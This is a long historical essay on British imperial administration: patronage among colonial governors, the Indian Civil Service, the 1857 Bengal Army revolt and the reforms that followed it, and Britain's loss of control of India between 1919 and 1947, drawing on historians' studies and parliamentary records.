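Connected governors might have differed from others in ability or ambition. Xu therefore compared each governor with himself. Ministers changed about every three years, for reasons that had little to do with any one colony, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything. The equation for pay, in words, is:

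log of salary = β × connected + fixed effect of the governor + effect of the year + controls + error

The governor's fixed effect controls for whatever stayed the same about him, so β measures how much more he earned when he had a connection, which was about 10 percent. Each post had a fixed salary, so the minister could not pay a friend more for the same job, and the gain within the same colony was close to zero. Connected governors earned more because the minister moved them to larger, better-paid colonies.

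Governors usually served six years in a colony, so the minister often changed during a governor's term. Xu compared years within the same appointment and found that a governor raised about 4 percent less revenue while he was connected to the minister. Public works spending outside the routine budget fell by about 11 percent. Connected governors also passed more exemptions from import duty. Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, a summary of the published paper, attributes the loss of revenue mainly to exemptions for the settler elite. Xu's explanation is that a governor whose friend would promote him anyway had less reason to resist local pressure or to work at collecting taxes.

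In 1930 an official inquiry under Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the home civil service, led to an independent appointments board. The Secretary of State still signed the appointments, but he no longer controlled the selection through his private secretary. Before the reform, a connection raised a governor's salary by nearly 13 percent. Afterwards, the differences in salary and revenue between connected and unconnected governors were both indistinguishable from zero.

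Xu compares each governor with himself, so it is hard to explain these results by saying that ministers' friends were worse governors. His measure of friendship is cruder. Many men 16 steps apart in a family tree had never met, so the true effect of friendship is probably larger than the estimate. The evidence on revenue also comes from few cases, because connections changed during only 15 percent of appointments. The end of patronage coincided with the Depression, and although Xu allows for shocks that hit every colony in a given year, he cannot rule out every other change in how the Colonial Office worked. Lower revenue was a failure by London's standards, since it expected colonies to pay their way. It might have helped farmers who escaped a tax, though exemptions on settlers' imports would have done little for them.

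The study leaves out India, where the ICS held almost all the important posts below the viceroy and the governors of Bombay and Madras.

### How united was the Indian Civil Service?

By 1900 the ICS had a reputation for honesty, ability and common purpose. Better pay probably did more for its honesty than any other reform. E. C. Bayley, a member of the viceroy's council, calculated in 1875 that Indian salaries were 300 or 400 percent more generous than English ones. A collector with such a salary, and a pension to follow, would have been foolish to risk them for a landlord's bribe of a few thousand rupees.

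The examination explains less than its reputation suggests. Spangenberg, who read the private letters of viceroys and officers alongside government files, found that it did not attract the graduates it was designed for. Oxford and Cambridge men fell from 62 percent of candidates in 1858 to about 8 percent in 1874, as private tutors called crammers prepared boys for the papers more cheaply than a university could. Abler students often preferred careers in Britain. Officers of the 1860s and 1870s therefore had no common university education to unite them, although later changes to the examination brought in more graduates.

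The recruits did come from similar families. Among 668 recruits between 1860 and 1874, Spangenberg counts 76 percent from the professional middle class, including 184 sons of clergymen. Only 10 percent were sons of peers or landed gentry. The middle-class recruits had no estate to go home to and depended on their salaries and pensions.

Family ties still mattered higher up the service after nomination had ended. When Sir Richard Temple took charge of the Central Provinces in the 1860s, he asked his cousin, H. C. Rivett-Carnac, to suggest friends or relatives to assess the land revenue. Rivett-Carnac recommended four men, two of them related to him by marriage. Alfred Lyall and Charles Elliott later governed provinces as lieutenant-governors, Charles Bernard became chief commissioner of Burma, and Charles Grant became a senior secretary in the central government. All four may have been able,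 but the examination controlled only entry to the service, and a recommendation could still determine which officials got noticed.

Spangenberg concludes that the service had very little team spirit. Officers sent the government hundreds of petitions about slow promotion. In Bengal, judges and executive officers quarrelled so bitterly that court reform stalled, while the backlog in the lower civil courts grew from 83,243 cases in 1889 to 90,707 in 1896. He finds that officers acted together mainly when something threatened their pay, prospects or hold on the senior posts.

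Leave rules introduced in 1868 let an officer take long leave and return to the same post. Somebody had to act for him, somebody else had to act for the substitute, and they all moved again when he came back. In 1881 T. C. Hope, the financial secretary, found that only 56 of 163 officers in Bengal were doing the jobs they officially held. He proposed that officers returning from leave should keep their rank and salary but not a claim to a particular post. Provincial governments objected that officers would lose out, and the central government dropped the plan. In 1898–99 only 11 of 232 districts kept the same officer throughout, and 112 changed hands three times or more. Collectors left before their village accountants and sheristadars did partly because the service had successfully defended its own conditions.

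Officers also united against sharing power. In 1883 the government introduced the Ilbert Bill, which would have let Indian judges and magistrates try Europeans in country districts. Europeans in India protested furiously, and many civil servants supported them. The government then gave accused Europeans the right to a jury that was at least half European or American. Spangenberg notes that the government did not seriously propose employing more Indians in the senior service for the rest of the century, because officers resented the idea and the government feared losing recruits in Britain.

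The effect on officers' judgement is harder to document, because few men record the opinions they decided not to express. The promotion system gives the best clue. Officers were promoted by seniority, so an ordinary one gained little by arguing with his superiors and could be posted to an unhealthy district if he annoyed them. An ambitious officer needed a patron among those superiors. Lord Elgin's private secretary described the ideal in 1894: "Happy is the province that has no history." A year later, as Open Magazine recounts, the officer H. Fielding-Hall complained that young secretaries read old circulars and repeated the errors in them in the name of precedent. Lord Curzon, as viceroy, wrote privately of his officers' "torpor" and "worship of the status quo", but in 1921, when Indian nationalists were attacking the service, he declared that in India he had been "magnificently served".

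Spangenberg relies heavily on witnesses like Curzon, who were not neutral. Viceroys were mostly aristocrats who looked down on the sons of clergymen, and petitions came from men with grievances. In *'Our Rule in India rests wholly on ourselves'*, a thesis on Bengal's district officers between 1850 and 1905, Kavanagh (2017) agrees that the service was less coherent than historians have assumed but rejects the idea that it was passive, arguing that district officers influenced policy. Both could be right, since an officer might have plenty of influence over how his district was governed and still find it unwise to question whether Britain should govern it.

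Spangenberg singles out Henry Beveridge and Henry Cotton as two of the few officers who accepted that foreigners could never understand India well enough to govern it properly. Cotton wrote in 1905 that rule by a few isolated foreign visitors could not be permanent. His rise to chief commissioner of Assam is little evidence that the service rewarded independence, because he was an insider. His family had served in India for four generations, and Elliott, a friend since Cotton's schooldays, had made him chief secretary of Bengal.

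## Why did the Bengal Army revolt in 1857, and what did the British change?

Most of the soldiers who backed the Company's few officials were Indian. The British called them sepoys, and they served in three separate armies, named after Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The Bengal Army was the largest and garrisoned the north from Calcutta to the Afghan frontier. In 1857 about half of its regular soldiers mutinied, and the British disarmed or disbanded most of the others. For some months the Company lost control of much of the Ganges plain.

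The figures below come from *East India Company armies on the eve of the Indian rebellion* (2013), an online copy of an older table.

| Army | British soldiers | Indian soldiers | Indians for each Briton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 21,432 | 137,571 | 6.4 |
| Madras | 8,708 | 49,252 | 5.7 |
| Bombay | 9,360 | 44,928 | 4.8 |
| All three | 39,500 | 231,751 | 5.9 |

Local forces, contingents and military police added another 79,000 Indians, raising the overall ratio of Indians to British to nearly eight to one. The British total may be slightly low, since *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) gives 43,000.

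Sepoys outnumbered British soldiers almost as heavily in Madras, where the army stayed quiet, so numbers alone cannot explain the revolt. The Bengal Army differed more in whom it recruited. Around 1850, according to The Victorian Web, Hindus made up 83 percent of its sepoys and were mostly from higher castes, while the Hindus in the Bombay Army were mostly from lower castes. Many Bengal sepoys also came from the same districts, in and around the kingdom of Oudh (now usually spelled Awadh), so men in different regiments were often neighbours or relatives.

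### The cartridges

In 1856 the Bengal Army began to receive the new Enfield rifle. Soldiers at the time loaded their guns from paper cartridges containing powder and a ball. They bit off the end, poured the powder down the barrel and rammed in the rest. The Enfield's barrel had grooves, so the lower part of its cartridge needed grease. The arsenals used a mixture that was nearly half tallow, and nobody told them which animal the fat should come from. Cow fat would have offended Hindus, and pig fat would have offended Muslims. The commander-in-chief had warned of this in 1853.

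In January 1857 a low-caste labourer at Dum-Dum, near Calcutta, asked a high-caste sepoy for a drink from the sepoy's pot. When the sepoy refused, the labourer told him he would soon lose his caste anyway by biting cartridges covered in the fat of pigs and cows. On 22 January most of the Indian soldiers training there asked for wax and oil instead. Within five days the government agreed and ordered the depots to issue ungreased cartridges and let the men apply their own grease.

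Wagner (2017) points out in *Rumours and Rebels* that the army never distributed greased cartridges to the sepoys. The closest it came was a test in 1853–55, when sepoy guards carried samples in their pouches to see how the grease held up in the climate, and nobody complained.

After the concession, soldiers still objected, first to the paper of the new cartridges and then to the old musket cartridges. On 26 February the 19th Native Infantry, at Berhampore, refused to prepare for an exercise with blank rounds of a kind the army had used for years. In April the government changed the drill so that soldiers tore the cartridge by hand. At Meerut, north-east of Delhi, 85 of 90 picked cavalrymen still refused the cartridges.

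### Pay, promotion and the annexation of Oudh

David concludes from these shifting objections that the cartridges were mainly a pretext, and that conditions peculiar to the Bengal Army caused the mutiny. Sepoys earned seven rupees a month. They were promoted by seniority, so they were usually old by the time they became officers, and even then they ranked below the newest British officer. When the Company annexed Sind and the Punjab in the 1840s, sepoys posted there lost the extra allowance for serving abroad. The government disbanded one regiment in 1844 for refusing to go to Sind without extra benefits, and in 1849–50 the commander-in-chief heard that 24 regiments were in touch with one another over pay. From 1856 new recruits also had to swear to serve overseas, though many high-caste families thought such service polluting.

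British officers left their regiments for better-paid staff and civil posts whenever they could, so the sepoys had fewer officers they trusted with such complaints. Colonel Wheler of the 34th Native Infantry returned to his regiment in 1856 after seven years away, and he regularly urged Indians, including sepoys, to become Christians.

In February 1856 the Company annexed Oudh, accusing its king of misgovernment. Until then, sepoys from Oudh could send their lawsuits through the British Resident, which made them important men at home. One cavalryman said that the best people in his village used to rise when he approached, but "now the lowest puff their pipes in my face".

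To test whether religion was the main cause, David compares Bengal with Madras. One district in the south had nearly 40,000 Christian converts by 1850, far more than any in the north, and Hindus there had formed societies to resist the missionaries. If fear for religion were enough to cause a mutiny, the Madras Army should have risen too. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Madras had fewer high-caste sepoys with status to lose. Religion and working conditions were also hard to separate in Bengal, where a man who lost caste could no longer eat with his comrades.

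### Why would nobody go first?

Many of the men who refused the cartridges did not claim to believe the rumour. In March, detachments from 41 regiments were learning to use the rifle at Ambala, north of Delhi. One of their Indian officers told the instructor, Lieutenant Martineau, that they would not fire the new cartridges until they knew their comrades at home would accept it. A few days later two of the trainees visited their own regiment's camp. The men there would not let them into the tents, and an Indian officer taunted them by saying they had become Christians.

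The commander-in-chief, General Anson, assured the Indian officers at Ambala that the rumour was false. The officers answered that they knew this, but that their regiments and villages believed it. A month later, the cavalrymen at Meerut gave the same reason for refusing the cartridges, and said they would take them if the other regiments did.

A sepoy therefore had good reason to refuse a cartridge he knew to be harmless, as long as he expected others to refuse it. British officers' assurances about the grease could not help him, because the officers could not assure him of what the other regiments would do.

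Sepoys had several ways of finding out. Regiments that had served together wrote to each other. In February an Indian doctor at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, overheard a sepoy say that his comrades had written to regiments at Berhampore and Dinapore asking for support. A guard from the 34th arrived in Berhampore the day before the 19th refused to drill. Trainees carried news to and from the rifle depots, and men going on leave took it to their villages.

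The government's punishments spread the news further. It disbanded the 19th at the end of March in front of four other regiments and sent the men home, where some of them met sepoys of the 17th, who mutinied in June. It hanged Mungul Pandy, a sepoy of the 34th who had attacked two Europeans at Barrackpore while some 400 of his comrades looked on. It then hanged the Indian officer who had refused to arrest him. Officers at other stations read out the order announcing the second execution. When the garrison at Delhi heard it on the morning of 11 May, one regiment hissed and shuffled its feet.

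### Chapatis and other signs

Early in 1857, watchmen across northern India began passing chapatis, flat unleavened breads, from village to village. Smithsonian Magazine's *Pass It On* describes how Mark Thornhill, the magistrate at Mathura, found four on his desk one February morning. A man had come out of the jungle and given them to a watchman, telling him to make four more and take them to the next village. The chapatis travelled up to a hundred miles in a night.

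Officials could not agree on what the chapatis meant. University of Illinois Chicago's *Chapati in History and Literature* quotes the Victorian historian Sir John Kaye, who recorded that many thought they were a warning of some kind, while others laughed at the idea. A newspaper friendly to the government wondered whether they were treason or a joke. Some Indians thought the government had sent them out to announce that everyone would soon have to eat the same food as Christians.

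After the revolt, many British writers treated the chapatis as the signal of a conspiracy. Wagner rejects this in *The Great Fear of 1857*, the earlier edition of his book, according to a review in Connections, an online history forum. Cholera was spreading through central and northern India in the second half of 1856, and he argues that the chapatis drew attention to the disease. People did pass food from village to village to carry off sickness, so his explanation does not depend on hidden organisers. It also shows why the chapatis were useless to a magistrate as a sign, since the people passing them on did not know what they meant either.

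Other signs deserved more attention. From January, somebody kept setting fire to officers' bungalows and to the huts of Indian soldiers who had agreed to use the cartridges, and no witness came forward at Ambala despite a large reward. Sepoys refused to eat flour because they believed the government had mixed it with ground bones. Major Burroughs of the 17th had run a network of informers during his twelve years as adjutant, but when he returned to command the regiment early in 1857, nobody would tell him anything. This was an example, within one regiment, of the loss of everyday information that Bayly described.

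Senior officers noticed the discontent, but most looked for an outsider who had stirred it up. General Hearsey, who commanded at Barrackpore, first blamed a Hindu religious society in Calcutta and later the advisers of the deposed king of Oudh. Lord Canning, the governor-general, thought that many sepoys were sincerely alarmed but that civilians had caused the alarm. Anson believed that pampering had made the men insolent. Under all three views, the remedy was to punish ringleaders and reassure everyone else.

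On 9 May the army put the 85 cavalrymen, most of them sentenced to ten years, in irons in front of the whole Meerut garrison. That evening an Indian officer warned Lieutenant Hugh Gough that the infantry would revolt the next day. Gough told his superiors, who dismissed the warning. The infantry revolted at about five the following afternoon, and the cavalry joined them. They killed officers and civilians, freed the prisoners and headed for Delhi, where Bahadur Shah, the 82-year-old heir of the Mughal emperors, lived on a British pension. He became the revolt's figurehead.

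### Was it planned?

David thinks small groups in many regiments planned to overthrow the British and used the cartridges to win over the rest. In Wagner's account, frightened men reacted to rumours. At Meerut, the rumours were that the army had ordered 2,000 sets of fetters for the sepoys and that British troops were on their way.

Some evidence suggests that the rising was not purely spontaneous. Somebody cut the telegraph line between Meerut and Delhi an hour or more before it began, and Gough's informant knew which day it would happen. The evidence for a general plot is weaker. Much of it comes from witnesses who testified after the British had won, including a spy and the Delhi king's own physician, and who had reason to tell the British what they wanted to hear. After leaving Meerut, most of the mutineers wanted to go somewhere other than Delhi. David answers that only a few of them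 knew the plan. But if the plotters could be that few, almost anything the majority did would fit his theory, which makes it very hard to test.

He has firmer evidence for what the mutineers wanted once they had rebelled. Many regiments kept their ranks and discipline, and Indian officers took the posts and titles of colonels and majors. At Lucknow they agreed to crown a new king of Oudh only if he paid them double and let the army approve appointments. This suggests the soldiers were looking for a better employer, though they could have mutinied out of fear in May and started bargaining over pay in June. The reviewer in Connections doubts that they had been looking for other work. The safest conclusion is that regiments were in contact and expected trouble, but nobody has proved they had a common plan.

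The argument about the revolt has also been political from the start. Pinch (2025), in *A madness ate into all the Army*, notes that the British naturally explained it as Indian madness, while nationalists later insisted on their own interpretation. One of them, V. D. Savarkar, called the revolt a war of independence in a 1909 book.

### Why did the revolt fail?

David's count of 81,736 Bengal soldiers covers regular troops and irregular cavalry but not men who were on leave. About 43,700 mutinied, the British disarmed or disbanded 29,800, and 8,200 stayed loyal. Peasants and landlords joined the rebels in Oudh and parts of the neighbouring provinces, where many had lost land or feared losing it. Man Singh, the largest landlord in one Oudh district, had lost all but three of his villages in the 1856 tax settlement.

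The revolt hardly spread beyond the north. The Madras Army stayed loyal, and so did most of the Bombay Army, although its 27th Infantry mutinied at Kolhapur in July, according to Scroll.in. Bengal proper, with its landlords secure under the Permanent Settlement, was mostly quiet. The Company had conquered the Punjab with the help of Bengal sepoys only eight years earlier, and many Sikhs there did not want those sepoys in power. The Sikh princes of Patiala, Jind and Nabha guarded the road to Delhi, Hyderabad's chief minister kept his state out of the revolt, and Nepal sent troops to help the British. The Maharaja of Gwalior's own contingent mutinied, but he delayed the troops for months by giving them three months' pay and playing their factions against each other.

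The telegraph mattered in the first two days of the revolt. Operators at Delhi sent a warning on 11 May before the line went dead. It reached Lahore the next day, and officers there disarmed their sepoys on the morning of 13 May, before those men could learn of the rising for themselves. The rebels cut most lines within days, and the British could not restore them until early 1858. The Connections review disputes the telegraph's reputation for having saved British India, and the reviewer is probably right about the campaigns. London had no telegraph to India and heard nothing until late June.

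Canning called in British troops from Burma, Ceylon and the Persian Gulf, where a war with Persia had just ended, and diverted an expedition bound for China. More came from Britain over the following months, and by 1859 there were 98,000 British soldiers in India. The reinforcements mattered most in the reconquest of Oudh in 1858. Delhi had fallen in September 1857, before most of them arrived, to a force sent mainly from the Punjab, more than half of it Indian.

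The rebels also struggled to run an army without a treasury. The king at Delhi promised sepoys ten rupees a month, but by early September the army was demanding 573,000 rupees a month and he could pay each sepoy only one rupee. Command passed from the royal princes to Bakht Khan, an Indian artillery officer, and then to a committee of twelve.

### More British soldiers, and nearly all the guns

In 1858 the British government set up a royal commission under the war secretary, Major-General Jonathan Peel, to decide what kind of army India should have. No Indian sat on it. It recommended 80,000 British soldiers, with no more than two Indian soldiers for each British one in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay, counting only cavalry and infantry. This was meant to ensure that British troops could defeat the sepoys if they combined again. Every two Indian regiments would also share a brigade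 with a British one, so that no major station would be without British soldiers, as Delhi had been.

At full strength this allowed for 190,000 sepoys. A critic in Parliament complained that it left out the military police, who hardly differed from sepoys (Hansard). The government cut the Indian forces much further, from 265,000 men before the revolt to 114,000 by 1865 (Hansard, 1865). Only about 8,000 of the Bengal Army's 120,000 sepoys kept their places, according to *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*. The ratio of British to Indian soldiers stayed near one to two until 1914, and in 1930 a minister put it at 1 to 2.4 for the whole army (Hansard, 1930).

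This was the most expensive change. A British soldier cost several times as much as a sepoy, and Indian taxpayers paid for him, including part of his training in Britain. Suppressing the revolt had already added about £40 million to India's debt, and in 1860 the government introduced an income tax. British troops could also cause trouble. The Company's European soldiers protested when the Crown took them over without asking, and the government had to offer them concessions and discharges. The Spectator reported in 1859 that Peel's commissioners were so divided over whether India should keep a separate British force that they made no joint recommendation.

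The commission also wanted British soldiers to man nearly all the artillery. Sepoy gunners had taken their batteries with them when they revolted in 1857, and one of them, Bakht Khan, had commanded the rebel army. The government kept only a few Indian batteries, mostly for mountain warfare. The rule worked, but Indians had no field artillery of their own until 1935, so India was short of trained gunners when the Second World War began.

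### Regiments that would not combine

Sir Charles Wood, Secretary of State for India from 1859, wanted an army whose parts would not sympathise with one another. If one regiment mutinied, he wrote, he would like the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". This was hard to arrange. Mixing castes and religions throughout a regiment would stop it from acting as one body, but the soldiers might in time form a new common identity. Recruiting a regiment from a single group would make it united, but leave it with little in common with other regiments.

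In 1862 the government mixed men from different groups throughout fifteen Bengal infantry regiments, put a different group in each company of sixteen others, and recruited each of the rest from one group or one district. Officers of the fully mixed regiments later reported that their men had lost their sense of difference through long service together and had become proud of the regiment. The government saw this as a danger and ended full mixing in 1883.

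The British also stopped relying on the old recruiting grounds. By 1893 only nine of the 64 Bengal infantry regiments consisted of high-caste men, and most recruits came from the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. This gave those regions leverage over the government. In 1907 the viceroy vetoed a Punjab land law after protests by farming families that supplied many soldiers.

### Officers, pay and the later mutinies

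Peel's commission and the reforms that followed dealt with several of the complaints David lists. From 1861 each Indian regiment had only six British officers and a doctor, chosen for the post and paid extra for it, and Indian officers commanded the companies. Promotion depended more on ability. Indian officers and cavalrymen got higher pay, but ordinary infantrymen's pay stayed at seven rupees a month until 1895. The monthly cost of an infantryman's food and other supplies rose from 3.4 rupees in 1848 to 4.7 in 1875. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of recruits.

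David counts twenty mutinies between 1858 and 1947, half of them during the world wars. None happened before 1886, and most were small, peaceful protests about pay or conditions. He credits the reforms for the contrast with 1857, but the government changed almost everything at once, so the record cannot show which reform was responsible.

The First World War partly tested whether the costly ratio of British to Indian soldiers was necessary. In the war's early months, Britain moved so many British soldiers from India to other fronts that the viceroy, Lord Hardinge, later claimed only about 15,000 remained. No general mutiny followed, which suggests that the ratio mattered less than its designers believed, at least for a few months at a time.

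Separating the regiments probably mattered more, though it guarded only against mutiny spreading from one regiment to another. In 1915 the 5th Light Infantry mutinied at Singapore and killed some of its officers, after rumours about where the army was sending it and anger over the war against Muslim Turkey. All its men were Muslims, so such a grievance could spread quickly through the regiment, but the mutiny did not spread to the rest of the army. In the navy, which mixed its crews, a mutiny spread from port to port in 1946.

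### Religion, princes and landlords

In November 1858 Queen Victoria's proclamation denied any wish to impose Christianity on Indians and forbade officials to interfere with their beliefs or worship. It was meant to remove the fear behind the cartridge rumour. Peel's commissioners did not mention religion in their report, and David infers that they did not think it central, although their task was only to organise an army. The Queen's promise probably helped to calm people, but it also made officials timid about reform. The government waited until 1891 to raise the age of consent for girls from ten to twelve, and after loud protests it did little to enforce the law.

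The proclamation also publicly promised an end to annexation and pledged to respect the princes' treaties. Canning compared the loyal states to breakwaters in a storm. In 1862 he sent most of the larger states written guarantees that a ruler without a son could adopt an heir, which reversed Dalhousie's policy. In Oudh, Canning tried force before he bargained with the landlords. In March 1858 he proclaimed the confiscation of nearly all the land in the province, which gave them a strong reason to keep fighting. After they had submitted and recovered their estates, he gave some of them magistrates' powers.

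The alliance achieved its purpose. No major prince took up arms against the British again, and many sent troops and money in the world wars. Most of the harm fell on the princes' subjects and the landlords' tenants. In Oudh, tenants had little protection against eviction for decades, because the government was reluctant to offend the landlords whose loyalty it had won with concessions.

No reform dealt with the officers' fear of another 1857. During the revolt, officials in western India heard that villagers near Cambay were passing bundles of twigs from one village to the next. According to Scroll.in, the villagers said they were tracing a thief and the twigs matched the size of his footprint. The officials accepted this explanation but still asked the legislative council in Calcutta to ban carrying signs between villages. In 1894, when smears of mud appeared on trees in Bihar, officials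 thought of the chapatis that had passed between villages before the revolt.

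## How did Britain lose control of India between 1919 and 1947?

British control of India weakened over almost thirty years, during which the army mostly obeyed and the Indian Civil Service stayed about the same size. Officers feared another revolt like that of 1857, but none came. In August 1947 Britain handed its powers to the new states of India and Pakistan. Historians still argue about how much power it had already lost by then and how much it gave up by choice.

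In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, told Parliament that Britain aimed to gradually develop self-governing institutions in India. He set no date, but from then on officers, recruits and village headmen had reason to expect that British rule would eventually end.

### Why officers were leaving by 1924

The Government of India Act of 1919 divided each provincial government in two, an arrangement called dyarchy. Ministers answerable to elected councils took over education, public health, agriculture and local government. The governor and his appointed councillors kept the police, the courts and land revenue. A collector might now take orders from an Indian minister about schools and from the governor about riots.

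District officers soon needed clear orders about riots. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi, who led the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, asked Indians to boycott government schools, courts and offices. The viceroy held back from repression to avoid driving moderate Indians towards Gandhi. In the districts this looked like weakness. *The Indian Civil Service 1919–1924* (Ewing, 1984) cites a later complaint by the United Provinces government that Delhi's orders were often indecisive and that district officers "did not know where they stood". When protesters attacked a settlement officer in Bengal, his colleagues took it as proof that they were easy targets and that their superiors might use them as scapegoats.

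Officers also had grievances about money. Prices had risen sharply during the First World War, the fare home had become a burden, and in Bombay promotion had stalled. Officers petitioned London in large numbers, and in September 1921 their association sent a deputation to complain to the viceroy. The government in London let men who disliked the reforms retire early on a pension proportional to their service, and by 1924 about 345 officers of the ICS and the other senior services had done so.

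Few British graduates wanted to join the Indian Civil Service (ICS). The war had interrupted the examinations, and London filled some places by nominating former soldiers. In 1922 a committee under Lord MacDonnell, a retired ICS officer, investigated the shortage of British candidates. That May the government in Delhi asked the provinces whether it should cut British recruitment. In August the prime minister, David Lloyd George, called the ICS the "steel frame" of Indian government and said he could see no time when India could do without its British members. Graduates who compared the two statements could not tell how long a career in the ICS would last.

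Ewing concludes that the overworked Indian Civil Service seemed unable to govern India in these years. But the service recovered, and in the early 1930s it helped to defeat a larger protest movement. The lasting damage was in recruitment, because a year with few recruits in the early 1920s left the service short of experienced men twenty years later.

### Half British, half Indian

The remedy was planned Indianisation, the replacement of British officers in the Indian services by Indians. In June 1923 the government appointed a commission under Lord Lee, a British politician. Four of its nine members were Indian (The Tribune, *The Lee Commission report*). Its report of March 1924 recommended better pay and free passages home for British officers. It also recommended that half the ICS be Indian in about fifteen years, a target the government accepted (Hansard, 1926). Indians promoted from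 the provincial services would fill a fifth of the senior posts, and the examinations would supply equal numbers of British and Indian recruits. In 1925 the examinations produced 21 European and 22 Indian recruits (Hansard, 1925).

Banglapedia's *Lee Commission* notes that some British officers thought the commission's report too generous to Indians, while Indian politicians objected to the extra pay for Europeans and to the pace of Indianisation.

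The target took fifteen years because a cadre changes slowly. Potter found that officials set yearly recruitment at 7.7 percent of a province's senior posts, so a province with 130 such posts took ten new men a year. Because the government could not easily replace a missing group of recruits later, it worked hard to keep the numbers of British and Indian recruits equal. By the mid-1930s too few British candidates were winning places in the London examination, so from 1936 the government also chose some by interview. In 1938 it planned to take 18 British recruits from the examination and 14 more by selection, and it limited the Indians admitted through London to ten. The examiners announced an eleventh by mistake because they had taken one of the ten, F. K. Sheldon, for a European. The government also used nomination to adjust the balance between religions. Of the 87 Muslims who entered the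 ICS between 1922 and 1943, Potter counts 58 who had failed the examination and were nominated.

On paper the plan succeeded. The ICS was 49 percent Indian in 1939, fifteen years after the report, and Indians outnumbered Europeans from 1940. Then the Second World War cut the supply of British recruits, and in 1941 London found only four for the ICS.

### Serving the men they had jailed

The Government of India Act of 1935 ended dyarchy in the provinces and put all provincial departments, including police and land revenue, under elected ministers. Indian Civil Service officers still had contracts with the Secretary of State in London, who guaranteed their pay and pensions. Under section 93, a governor could dismiss the ministers and run the province himself if its government broke down.

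Congress won the 1937 elections in most provinces and by the end of 1938 was governing eight of the eleven. Officers of the Indian Civil Service (ICS) drafted papers for ministers whom they or their colleagues had sent to prison a few years before. A former officer who wrote a history of the service under the pen name Philip Woodruff remarked that "it is hard to serve where you have ruled" (quoted in Beaglehole, 1977). In *From Rulers to Servants*, Beaglehole argues that historians had concentrated on the transfer of power from Britons to Indians and neglected a second transfer, from administrators to politicians. Indian ICS officers lost authority to the ministers just as British ones did.

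Epstein (1982), in *District Officers in Decline*, traced the change in the villages of Bombay province. By 1927 the boards that ran local roads and schools there all had presidents from outside the government, so the collector had fewer favours to give. His control over land revenue then weakened. In 1928 farmers in Bardoli, in Gujarat, refused to pay an increase of 22 percent, and an official inquiry cut it to about 6 percent. Two years later the Simon Commission reported that land revenue was fast ceasing to be a tax that the government could increase.

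Between 1930 and 1934 Congress organised civil disobedience, a campaign of open lawbreaking that included refusing to pay revenue. The government confiscated the land of many farmers who took part and sold some of it, promising the buyers that it would never take the land back. The Congress ministry that took office in Bombay in 1937 wanted to return the land to the farmers. Its revenue minister, Morarji Desai, had been a deputy collector until he resigned in 1930 to join the protests. The governor, Sir Roger Lumley, had to choose between keeping what he called "our former pledge" to the buyers and keeping the new constitution working smoothly. He decided that the constitution was his major responsibility, and the ministry restored the land in 1938.

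This probably did the collectors more harm than the original protests. People who had bought land on the government's word or helped enforce its orders had lost out, while those who resisted had gained. When a collector next asked a headman for help against Congress, the headman had reason to wonder whether the same government would be in office five years later. Epstein cites police reports from October 1942 in which officers were still discussing the effects.

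The Bombay case does not represent all of India. Gujarat was one of Congress's strongest regions, but even there Vallabhbhai Patel, its chief organiser, admitted at the end of 1931 that he could no longer easily rouse Bardoli to protest as strongly as before. The historian John Gallagher found that Congress was in decline in Bengal during the 1930s. In the Punjab, a party of landowners friendly to the British governed until 1947.

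### The revolt of 1942

In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India at war without consulting its politicians, and the Congress ministries resigned. Governors took over seven provinces under section 93, and their ICS officers ran them much as before 1937. So Britain could still take back the powers it had given to ministers, at least for a time.

By early 1942 Japanese armies were advancing through Burma. In *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Announcement to the House of Commons* (1942), Churchill repeated an earlier promise that India would become a self-governing Dominion after the war. His envoy, Sir Stafford Cripps, also offered India the right to leave the Commonwealth, and any province the right to stay out of the new Indian state. Both Congress and the Muslim League, a party that wanted a separate state or states for Muslims, rejected the offer.

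On 8 August 1942 Congress called on the British to quit India, and police arrested its leaders the next morning. Crowds cut railway and telegraph lines and attacked police stations and post offices. In Bihar and the east of the United Provinces, officials lost contact with some districts for days. Linlithgow told Churchill privately that it was the most serious rebellion since 1857. The government used 57 battalions against it and had made more than 90,000 arrests by the end of 1943. The official death toll was a little over a thousand.

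Unlike in 1857, the soldiers obeyed, and so did nearly all the Indian officials, although half the Indian Civil Service was Indian. The worst was over within weeks. The government was lucky to have so many troops in the country, since they were there only because it expected a Japanese invasion.

Keeping control of India strained the administration. Rural Bombay's police force grew by about 30 percent between 1939 and 1942. Officers were also running wartime controls on food and supplies, and retired men stayed at their posts because there was nobody to replace them. In November 1943, during the Bengal famine, governors across India told the new viceroy, Lord Wavell, that the services were "stretched to breaking point".

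Those who put down the revolt also had to think about their future under a Congress government. Hansard's *Secretary of State's Services* records that in 1947 an MP asked how many British and Indian officers had faced charges over the events of 1942. The minister did not know and said he would ask the government in Delhi, which by then included Congress members.

### Could the government still rely on its forces?

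The Indian Army grew to more than two million men during the Second World War, and the number of its Indian officers rose from a few hundred to over 8,000. Some Indian soldiers captured by the Japanese joined the Indian National Army and fought against Britain. In late 1945 the government tried three of their officers in Delhi for waging war against the King. The trial made them heroes to much of the country, including many serving soldiers. The court sentenced them to transportation for life, but the commander-in-chief, Sir Claude Auchinleck, cancelled the sentence. He told his senior officers that enforcing it would probably have led to mutiny.

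The navy mutinied soon afterwards. On 18 February 1946 sailors at a signals school in Bombay stopped work over bad food and a commander who insulted them. Within days about 20,000 men on 78 ships and at 20 shore stations had joined them. Riots broke out in Bombay in support, and more than 200 people died. British commanders threatened to sink the ships, but Patel persuaded the sailors to surrender on 23 February, after promising that Congress would try to protect them from punishment. The government now depended partly on its opponents to restore discipline in its forces.

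The mutiny's role in independence is sometimes overstated. On its second day, Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister, announced that three cabinet ministers would go to India to arrange a transfer of power. But the cabinet had decided to send them in January, before the mutiny began, and the fear that Auchinleck described also predated it.

The three ministers, known as the Cabinet Mission, left in June without a full agreement. Congress wanted a united India with a strong centre, and the Muslim League feared permanent rule by a Hindu majority. In August, riots in Calcutta killed 4,400 people by Wavell's count, injured 16,000 and left more than 100,000 homeless.

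### Wavell's eighteen months

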